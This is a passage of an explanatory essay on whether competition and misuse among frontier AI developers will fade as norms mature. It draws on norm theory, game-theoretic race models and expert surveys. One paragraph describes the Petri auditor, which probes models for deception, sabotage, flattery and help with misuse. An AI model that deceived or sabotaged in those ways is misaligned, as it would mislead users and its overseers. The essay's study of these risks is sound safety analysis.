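# Will competition and misuse in AI development decline as norms mature?

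## What does it mean to expect rivalry and misuse to fade as norms mature?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and are known as frontier developers. They compete to build more capable models and to win customers, money and government favour. "Rivalry" here means that competition, whether or not it damages safety. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. The person or group responsible may be a customer who has a chatbot write fraudulent emails, a thief who steals a model, a state that uses one to build weapons, or a developer that uses its own system against the public.

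Some people expect rivalry and misuse to subside as the field matures. The idea is appealing because older industries were also careless early on. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that in the early decades of the car, people did not treat safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. If AI follows the same path, professional and social norms will eventually end today's scramble.

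### Three claims that can come apart

That expectation bundles together three separate claims:

- Rivalry itself will fade, so that developers compete less hard than they do now.
- Rivalry will stay, but it will stop eroding safety.
- Deliberate misuse will fade.

Suppose two developers compete for every customer, but both run a full set of safety tests before every release because neither dares to skip them. Their rivalry has not faded, but it no longer erodes safety. If the two merged, their rivalry would end, but a fraudster could use the merged company's model as easily as before. Misuse could also fall while competition continued to damage safety. Better email filters would stop a good deal of AI-written fraud even if every developer were cutting its testing budget.

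Most people who talk about races have the middle claim in mind. In a race to the bottom, each developer lowers its safety standards because its rivals do, or might. In a race to the top, one developer's higher standards push its rivals to match them. A developer may be competing as hard as it can in either race.

### What counts as a norm

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave, which they uphold through approval, disapproval or sanctions. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) describes a law as an explicit rule, made by the state, that specifies whom it applies to and sets fixed penalties. A social norm is vaguer and often unspoken, and usually nobody can say when it began. Its penalties are informal (gossip, ridicule, ostracism, blacklisting), and unlike most laws it also carries rewards, such as praise and status.

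Habits also differ from norms. Most people brush their teeth in the morning and would continue if they learned that their neighbours had stopped. In the AI debate, confusing norms with self-interest causes the most trouble. A firm that repairs a faulty product because its customers would otherwise leave needs no norm to do so. Norms are useful where individual and group interests diverge, as with paying taxes or keeping a shared kitchen clean.

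A company that tests whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon might do so because a statute requires it, because its engineers have always done it, because big customers ask for the results, or because other developers do it and would think badly of a company that didn't. The behaviour looks the same from outside in all four cases. The difference shows when the statute lapses, the customers lose interest, or a rival stops testing and nobody objects.

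A social norm also differs from a moral norm, which people follow whatever others do. Bicchieri separates the two by the excuses people accept. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable defence for not paying one's dues, whereas "all my fellow soldiers did it" is no defence for murder. A developer that promises to hold back if its competitors do too is therefore offering to follow a social norm. That promise has some value, but it holds only as long as the developer believes its competitors are holding back.

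### What keeps a norm in place

Those beliefs are the core of Bicchieri's theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes it, someone who follows a norm believes that enough of the relevant group follows it (an empirical expectation) and that enough of the group expects her to follow it (a normative expectation). She may also believe that they will punish her if she does not. How many people are "enough" varies, so one person may go along once half the group does, while another waits for nearly everybody.

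A small game shows what these expectations do. Two developers must each decide whether to finish their safety tests or cut them short. Without a norm this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both cooperate. Bicchieri argues that a norm alters how the players rank the outcomes, and so turns the dilemma into a game of coordination:

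| What the two developers do | Rank of the outcome for the first developer, without a norm | Rank with a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both finish their tests | Second best | Best |
| The first cuts, the rival finishes | Best | Third |
| The first finishes, the rival cuts | Worst | Worst |
| Both cut | Third | Second best |

Without the norm, a developer does best by cutting, whatever its rival does. With the norm, it does best by finishing if it expects its rival to finish, but still does best by cutting if it expects its rival to cut. The norm therefore adds a good stable outcome without removing the bad one, and which one the rivals reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

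People often misjudge what others are willing to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. A similar error among developers would be enough to sustain a race that none of them wanted. The private opinions of AI researchers, however cautious, are therefore weak evidence that a safety norm exists. Their beliefs about what competitors will do and expect of them matter more.

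Norms can also break down. Bicchieri describes them as default rules that people follow without much thought until conforming requires too much sacrifice. In experiments that repeat a social dilemma many times, players tend to cooperate at first and stop once they see that cooperating leaves them worse off. Enforcement can fail too. A developer that publicly criticises a rival's testing invites scrutiny of its own tests and may sour a business relationship, while everyone shares the benefit, so each developer would rather leave enforcement to others. Sanctions work best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. The small number of frontier developers helps, but outsiders cannot easily check how a company tested a model.

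A norm is mature when most members of the group know it, follow it and enforce it, even when following it means giving something up. A widely shared opinion that companies ought to be careful falls well short of that standard.

### How norms spread

The best-known account of how norms mature comes from international politics. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) proposes that a norm has a life cycle of three stages. First, committed campaigners persuade a few states to adopt it. If enough states do, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly in a "cascade", as governments that never faced much pressure at home adopt it to gain legitimacy, fit in, or be well thought of. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

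Their main example is votes for women. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to grant women the vote, but some forty-eight more did so in the following twenty years. They suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it, and that it also needs the support of critical states, meaning those without which it cannot achieve its purpose. In AI, any developer near the frontier is probably critical in this sense, since one careless company with a highly capable model could do the harm that the rest are trying to prevent.

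The analogy between states and companies is loose, and Finnemore and Sikkink never presented the cycle as inevitable. Many new norms fail before they reach the tipping point. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the norms that take hold are good ones; duelling was once a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that corruption can persist even while it brings a society to the edge of collapse, so people won't necessarily drop a practice because it is harmful. In AI development, "release now, patch later" could become an established norm just as a safety rule could.

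The AI field has made at least one explicit attempt at the first stage. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The one on race avoidance reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) collected reactions to this principle. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought it would be difficult to police except through people accepting it. The philosopher Susan Schneider worried about countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy. Elon Musk had recently said that if a competitor races towards AI and you do not, "they will crush you".

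In Bicchieri's terms, the principle expressed a normative expectation. As is typical of a new norm, it gave nobody grounds to believe that competitors would comply and set no penalty if they did not.

### The argument, premise by premise

Stated as carefully as its supporters could wish, the argument runs:

1. AI is a young field and lacks mature norms about safety and use.
2. Norms form as a field gains experience.
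3. Once formed, norms bind rivals and would-be misusers, even when compliance is costly.
4. The norms form before AI does harm that nobody can reverse.

So rivalry will stop eroding safety, or fade altogether, and misuse will decline, in time to matter.

The first premise is the least controversial. How far it is true depends on how well developers have kept their own safety commitments, their public promises about testing, safeguards, disclosure and the conditions for holding back a model. If a company keeps a promise despite a commercial setback, that is evidence of a norm, while quietly rewriting it when a rival pulls ahead is evidence against one.

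The history of other industries can help show whether experience produces norms. But an industry may have become safer because its members came to expect safety of one another, or because a legislature required it, and only the former supports the premise as it stands. Experience can also weaken norms. When people break a safety rule many times without disaster, breaking it comes to feel normal, which sociologists call the normalization of deviance.

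The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which combines the claim that norms restrain rivals with the claim that they restrain misusers. Game theory, experiments on competition and the record of states and scientists with dangerous technologies all help assess the first claim. They are much less useful for the second, because misusers mostly do not belong to the group whose approval is at stake. A fraudster, for example, does not care what AI engineers think of him. Norms among developers might still reduce misuse indirectly by making safeguards standard practice. Evidence on attempted and successful attacks would help show how well those safeguards work and how easily people can get around them.

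The premises do not show that rivalry itself will fade. The Asilomar principle does not require anyone to stop competing. Patrick Lin, another philosopher whom Conn interviewed, said that competition is good and an arms race is bad. Mergers, bankruptcies or an agreement to hold back together might reduce rivalry, but none of these follows from a norm against cutting corners.

A norm that began with the Asilomar principles in 2017 and spread at the pace of women's suffrage would reach its tipping point in 2099. This comparison is probably too pessimistic, since a handful of companies can change faster than dozens of governments, and attitudes to smoking in public changed quickly. Still, the fourth premise is about how fast norms develop relative to AI, and evidence that norms eventually form doesn't show which is faster.

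### Who holds what

The pure version of the argument, that norms alone will reduce rivalry and misuse without help from law, is useful mainly as a limiting case. The best-known positions close to it all rely on something besides norms.

Lin comes closest to this expectation. To get people to cooperate and avoid an arms race, he told Conn, "you've got to develop the culture first", which leaves room for law to follow. He thought the AI community lacked cohesion because its members came from so many different fields.

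Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, want ethical norms and standards in place early to make arms races less likely. But they also want regulation wherever people use AI for highly consequential tasks, and they would put the main defences against misuse outside the models, for example in email filtering and the screening of orders for biological materials. Anthropic's idea of a race to the top depends on competitive pressure between companies and is compatible with regulation.

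The most direct challenge to the fear of a race to the bottom comes from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), he argued that the pressure to release new models has itself given companies strong reasons to make them better aligned, meaning more reliable at doing what their developers and users intend. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor. One AI system puts the model under test through long, realistic scenarios to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse, and another scores the result, which engineers can then work to improve. Rinehart reports that misalignment on this measure fell substantially at Anthropic over 2025, and that Google and OpenAI also made significant progress.

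This expectation draws on an older idea from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, that nobody knows in advance what will make a technology safe. On this view, societies find out by building, probing and correcting, and each correction makes the next one easier. A society that stops building because the next step might be dangerous therefore gives up the knowledge that would make that step safer.

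Rinehart admits that xAI is "a different story altogether" and that he sees no guarantee the trend will hold as capability grows by another order of magnitude. Both admissions matter more than he allows. If competition rewards alignment, xAI has presumably faced the same incentive, and an incentive that one frontier developer can ignore may push companies to be safer but does not ensure that all of them act safely.

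Markets reward some kinds of safety more than others. Customers notice and complain when a model lies to them or deletes their files, so the developer has its own reasons to fix the problem. They are much less likely to notice that a company skimped on protecting a model from theft, or on tests for a rare disaster whose victims would mostly be strangers. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a developer that slows down to restrict a dangerous capability or secure its models bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while the benefit goes to society at large. They conclude that relying on developers to act voluntarily is not enough.

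So Rinehart has probably identified a real but partial mechanism, which works through self-interest. If he is right, rivalry can improve some kinds of safety without any norm, which means those improvements would not be evidence that norms are maturing.

Other critics call directly for legislation. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which published Conn's article, did so in February 2026 in response to an ultimatum from the US Department of War. He said that safety must not depend on a company's internal policy, and that lawmakers should write the public's red lines into law. His objection would apply even to a company with an excellent policy, because the company can change it.

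### What experts expect by 2030

The work by Saeri and colleagues is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts rate items anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. One of these, "competitive dynamics", covers developers or states that race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its ratings cover only rivalry that erodes safety, so they don't show whether rivalry in general will fade. Another risk, "weapons and cyberattacks", covers much of what people fear from misuse.

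Both came out at the top. On a scale of severity from 1 to 5, each scored 3.49, level with dangerous AI capabilities. The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030, which the study defined as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses:

| Risk | If organisations and governments carry on as now | If they make practical, cost-effective efforts |
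|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | about 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | about 12% |

The estimate for competitive dynamics falls by more than half in the more hopeful scenario, but that scenario includes government action, so the drop does not show what norms alone would achieve. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario's description brief and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also cannot tell whether the estimate fell so steeply because the experts found the problem tractable or only because it started high. The gap between the two risks in the first column is also uncertain, because the margins of error overlap widely (12.0 to 21.6% for competitive dynamics, 15.1 to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks).

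The experts' figures are averages of informed opinion, and nobody can check them against a track record of AI catastrophes. They also give no separate estimate for the kind of harm the fourth premise is about, which would leave no chance to learn. A loss of $100 billion would be dreadful, but an economy can recover from it, and an industry might learn from it.

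## When can a safety norm survive among rivals, in theory?

Game theorists have long studied when competitors will hold back for their mutual good, and since 2013 some have built models of AI races. These models mostly take the rivalry as given and leave out misuse, so they can only help answer whether rivalry will stop eroding safety.

### Rivals who meet again

Bicchieri's solution to the prisoner's dilemma was a norm that changes what the players want. Repeated play is another solution, and it works even when developers care only about their own profits.

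Suppose two developers each release a model every few months, and before each release they decide whether to finish their safety tests or cut them short. Four letters stand for what a developer earns in one round:

- T (temptation): it cuts its tests while its rival finishes.
- R (reward): both finish.
- P (punishment): both cut.
- S (sucker's payoff): it finishes while its rival cuts.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. The symbol δ (delta) is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a developer gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if the developer is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

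Now let both developers follow a simple rule: finish the tests until the other one cuts, and cut every time after that. A developer that keeps to the rule earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat earns T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping to the rule pays at least as well as cheating if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5. S doesn't affect it, because a developer deciding whether to cheat doesn't count the victim's loss. If δ is the chance of another round, a threshold of 0.5 means the developers must expect to meet at least twice on average, which is a modest requirement.

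But this assumes that a developer notices cheating immediately. If a rival can hide its cheating for k rounds, it collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). If cheating stays hidden for four rounds, δ must be at least 0.84, which means the developers must expect to meet about six times instead of two. Outsiders can't easily check how a company tested a model, so the stricter condition is probably more realistic.

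Even when δ is high enough, the bad outcome is also stable, as it was with Bicchieri's norm. The formula therefore shows when a norm can last once developers have adopted it, but not that they will ever adopt it.

A known last round harms cooperation more than slow detection does. Suppose both developers know that there will be exactly ten releases. In the tenth, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both cut safety work. Both expect this, so neither gains anything in the tenth round by behaving well in the ninth, and they cut safety work there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier release, so cooperation never starts.

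Few real contests have a fixed final date, but suspecting that the end is near also weakens cooperation to some extent. Some people in AI expect that whoever first builds a sufficiently capable system will no longer need anyone else's goodwill. A developer that sees a 60% chance of its next release ending the contest has a δ of at most 0.4, which is too low to sustain the norm even if cheating is detected immediately.

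### One race, one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the purest version of a race with a finish line, in which the teams race once and nobody can retaliate afterwards. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which chance sets between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

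Only the winner's precautions matter. If its safety level is 0.7, its AI works with a probability of 70% and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more skill counts. When µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety, and when it is low, skimping is the main way to win.

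Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times its safety level. But it also adds the same small amount of risk in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. Below complete safety, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them.

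Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Information is dangerous here because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everybody's capability than only their own. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the danger rather than increasing it, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. However, this happens where the danger is already small. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%.

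In this model, a norm could lower the risk by reducing enmity (e). Halving e cuts the risk with five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Seeing more makes restraint easier in the repeated game and harder in the race, but the two models involve different kinds of information. Developers in the repeated game see whether a rival kept its promise, while those in the race see how close a rival is to winning. A company can in principle publish its safety tests without revealing how far along its next model is. Teams that race only once also cannot punish a cheat, so they can use what they learn only to race better.

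### Developers who copy whatever works

Companies usually decide how careful to be by copying successful competitors rather than by solving equations, and copying is also closer to how norms spread. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race this way, using evolutionary game theory, in which successful behaviour spreads by imitation.

A race in their model takes W rounds of development. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips the cost and moves at a faster speed, s > 1. Each round brings in a little income, and the first developer to finish wins a large prize, B, which developers share if they tie. A developer that always ignores safety has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

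If the race is short, the prize dwarfs the income from each round, and the rest is simple algebra. Two safe developers who tie each earn B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and would each earn s times as much, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, in other words if

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads is another matter. That depends on how each type fares against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. A safe developer earns B/(2W) against its own kind and, leaving the small income aside, nothing against an unsafe rival, which always beats it. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one and half of it from another unsafe one, so its earnings add up to three times s(1 − p)B/(2W). Safety comes out ahead only if

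p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Han and colleagues call the region between the two lines the dilemma zone. At s = 1.5, it covers chances of disaster from about 33% to 78%. At 50%, for example, every developer would do better if all were careful, but imitation still leads them to be careless. Even when cutting corners makes developers only 10% faster, the zone still runs from 9% to 70%.

Below the lower line, the model implies that unsafe development is better for all the developers. Han and colleagues report that their results hold even if competitors share the damage from a disaster, but the model still leaves out the public's losses. A bystander would hardly accept a 30% chance of disaster in exchange for the race finishing sooner, so the range in which society has a problem almost certainly starts below 33%.

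Retaliation and detection, two remedies from the repeated game, also fail in the short race. To retaliate, a developer could start safe, then copy its rival's previous move, which is often an effective strategy in repeated dilemmas. In a follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found that adding this strategy did not improve safety, since a developer that ignores safety throughout can still win the prize. For detection, the 2019 model includes a chance that others will catch an unsafe developer in any given round, but this chance appears in neither formula. A developer that is caught loses only that round's income, which is trivial compared with the prize.

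In a very long race, safe and reciprocating strategies take over instead, because developers care more about steady income than the prize. With a prize of 10,000 and an income of 4 per round, the prize is worth 100 per round if the race takes 100 rounds, but only 0.01 if it takes a million. Han and colleagues worry that developers in such a long race will be too cautious when the risk is low.

In the model, safety does well when decisive AI is far off. If developers come to believe it is close, they move from the long race towards the short one, so a safety norm could become harder to keep as the technology matures.

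### When ethics codes catch on

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), LaCroix and Mohseni asked more directly when people will adopt a proposed norm. By then, Jobin and colleagues had found 84 documents setting out AI ethics principles, 88% of them published since 2016. Hardly any of the documents had a means of enforcement.

The simulation has 100 researchers, who work in groups of up to 20. A researcher who follows the norm gives up a fraction of what she has. If enough members of her group follow it, nobody loses anything more. Otherwise, there is some chance that every member loses a further fraction, including those who complied. Researchers occasionally compare themselves with a colleague and tend to copy the one who is better off.

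Suppose a researcher starts with 100 points and must give up 10 to comply with a safety norm. If too few people comply, she has a 50% chance of losing 80 points, an average loss of 40. If her compliance would bring the group up to the number needed, she gives up 10 points to save 40 on average. If there is only a one in ten chance that she makes the difference, she gives up 10 to save 4 on average, so she would do better not to comply. In a large group, any one member seldom makes the difference.

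LaCroix and Mohseni find that norms do best in small groups, when compliance takes little sacrifice and people think failure would probably be very harmful. Under some conditions, the only stable outcome is that everyone ignores the norm, while under others there is also a stable outcome in which some comply and some don't. Partial compliance may be good enough for a code on documenting datasets, but it isn't enough for a norm against releasing a model that could help with a biological weapon.

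Having few frontier developers helps a norm survive, but what a developer loses by holding back a leading AI model makes survival much harder. Risk in the theoretical model means perceived risk, so a norm would lose support if developers cut corners for several years without a disaster. In the simulation, everyone who says they will comply does so, which means real uptake would presumably be lower.

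### Racing and pacing

Economists returned to these questions in 2026 with models in which a disaster hits every competitor, whoever causes it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a constant speed, g, which is below 1. While the more advanced firm is above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

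Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does, but equal progress by both raises both firms' profits, so they give up profit if they both hold back. Suppose two firms start with equal capability, at the safe limit, and their profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced. If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, keeping to the limit means growth of only 5%. Keeping to the limit is then better for the pair only if the risk from racing is equivalent to at least a 5% chance of disaster a year.

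What is good for the pair is not always stable, and Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of risk:

- When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium.
- When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- When it is high, pacing survives and racing doesn't.

A norm makes the most difference in the middle range of risk, where firms face the coordination problem that Bicchieri described. When the risk is low, appeals to self-interest won't produce restraint, and when it is high, firms need much less persuading.

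Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. But even if safety research advanced almost as fast as capability could, racing would still be an equilibrium over some range of risk. Secrecy makes pacing harder, as the four hidden rounds did in a less realistic setting. A firm that can develop a model internally for some time before anyone else sees it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

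Some of the assumptions favour racing and some favour restraint. The firms ignore any harm to the public, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms took it into account. Development costs nothing, and the safe limit rises whether or not anyone pays for safety research. There are only two firms, and both know how dangerous the technology is. That last assumption favours restraint, because in practice a firm that thinks the risk is low may race against one that thinks it is high.

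### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects safety. It assumes that firms see enormous value in being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and that AGI might cause a catastrophe. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the chance of catastrophe rises.

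Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has become a bad bet for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Agreeing that the race is a mistake would therefore not be enough to stop it.

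The effect of money also depends on the number of firms. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in the model, but with few competitors they can make it safer too, because firms can spend on both speed and safety. The model also gives some support to voluntary leadership. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. Making that commitment convincing is difficult, since competitors have little reason to slow down if the firm can drop its promise next month.

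### Eighteen months against sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the gap between racing and a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to accumulate, but it delays the lab's reward and may let a rival take the lead.

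A lab weighs one more month of delay by how much it reduces the total danger. It accepts the month only if the reduction clears a hurdle, and for a lab in a race the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, here three. The monthly discount rate, r, measures impatience and is set at 0.25%. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a share π of everything the labs stand to gain, here one half. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. At the value used here, 0.075 a month, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. With these values, the formula gives a racing lab a hurdle of about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, which is just r, or 0.25%. The hurdle is lower under a common rule because no lab loses its place by delaying and the labs count all of the danger, whereas a racing lab counts only its own third.

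| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, a head start counts half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
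| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an input. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan imposed the 50% share and then chose κ so that racing labs would settle on it. The model therefore assumes that competition produces an 18-month takeoff and calculates what else would follow, including the 69 months. Gan describes the numbers as an illustration, not as estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the real risk.

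These results are sensitive to the assumed danger. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the original case. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and neglect of the shared danger are enough to push labs past the 50% share, even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although Gan points out that an estimate for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general one.

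A limit on capability research reduces the risk of catastrophe less when only one lab adopts it. If a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three labs. Gan is less sure than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will follow. If one lab makes a small cut, its rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps regardless, and speed up when the prize is small.

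A norm of devoting more computing power to safety has a similar weakness. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs put the remaining 75% into capability. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, while the same safety share under a common rule lowers it to 4%. Even if labs sincerely and widely followed a norm about testing, extra speed could therefore offset part of its benefit.

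Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on pace would fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This result depends partly on the model's set-up, in which each lab chooses one pace for the whole period and can't react if another breaks its word, so the labs again face a dilemma they play only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can react, and they sometimes hold back.

### What time changes, and what it leaves alone

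The condition for repeated cooperation does not depend on an industry's age. Developers who have dealt with each other for twenty years are no more trustworthy in that game than newcomers, unless they expect to keep dealing with each other. In the imitation models, time matters because behaviour takes time to spread, but developers copy whichever behaviour has the higher payoff. Inside the dilemma zone, careless development therefore becomes more common over time.

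Time helps directly in one respect, because safety knowledge grows over time in both Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's, even during a pause. This reduces the danger only if capability doesn't grow faster in the meantime, so extra time benefits only developers who have already slowed down.

Better detection is one change that can make a norm hold where it would otherwise fail, provided a developer caught cheating stands to lose enough future income. In the short race, a developer that is caught loses only one round's income and keeps the prize, so it still gains by cheating.

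So detection needs to be backed by a penalty. In the numerical example at the start, a fine of 2 on a developer that cuts corners alone reduces its payoff from 5 to 3, which is no more than it would get by being honest, and the rule holds however impatient the developers are. Rivals can supply penalties themselves, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Han and colleagues modelled safe developers that could slow an unsafe rival by slowing themselves equally. When the sanction was severe enough to stop both developers completely, safe behaviour prevailed throughout the dilemma zone. That remedy is drastic, and they warn that punishment can also hold back useful innovation. In several of their scenarios, helping careful rivals go faster avoids this problem.

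Whether a safety norm survives also depends on who can influence whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same race on networks of at least a hundred players. Unsafe conduct became much less common when a few players had far more connections than the rest, but barely changed on a uniform grid. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on an influential minority. It's doubtful how much of this applies to frontier AI, where there are only a handful of companies and all of them are prominent.

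A penalty can also take the form of exclusion. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a go-between that arranges for labs to share computing power and data, in return for a fee that covers the extra risk from faster progress. In the proposal, labs deal honestly because a cheat would lose access to profitable deals later. This works only if there are future deals to lose, and the proposal requires the go-between to launch before capabilities start to advance too quickly.

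A safety norm is easier to sustain when breaking it brings a smaller gain. If the temptation in the repeated game were 20 instead of 5, the threshold for δ would rise from 0.5 to 0.89; a smaller temptation would lower it. Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their findings would also reach foreign competitors, which the model omits.

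Having fewer rivals would usually help too, as it does in most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan each model. Developers could provide some of the detection and penalties through their own norm if they were willing to inspect and shun one another. They have far less control over the number of competitors or how much the winner stands to gain, which depend largely on investors, customers and governments.

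## Does competition wear norms down in practice?

Game theory shows when a safety norm could survive among rivals who calculate their own interests or copy whoever is winning. Real people also feel guilt and resentment, and firms have customers who may want something other than safety. Experiments and field data can detect these influences, although most come from ordinary people and businesses, not AI developers. This evidence is mainly about whether rivalry erodes safety.

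### A race for two pounds

The closest experiment to an AI race is a simple online game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 paid participants through the research website Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Han had earlier worked on the race model in which developers imitate one another.

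Each player took the part of a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half. They also earned a few points in each round:

| A player's points in one round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
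| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. But a winner could suffer a "setback" and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. For a winner who had played it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

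In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each get 59 points. If one of them chose Unsafe once, she would win by half a step and collect about 110 points, with at most a 10% chance of losing them. Players therefore had a strong incentive to edge ahead even in the riskiest version. But if both always chose Unsafe in that version, they would tie and keep only about 7 points each on average. In the 10% version, two players who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 points each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe, so they had no shared interest in safety.

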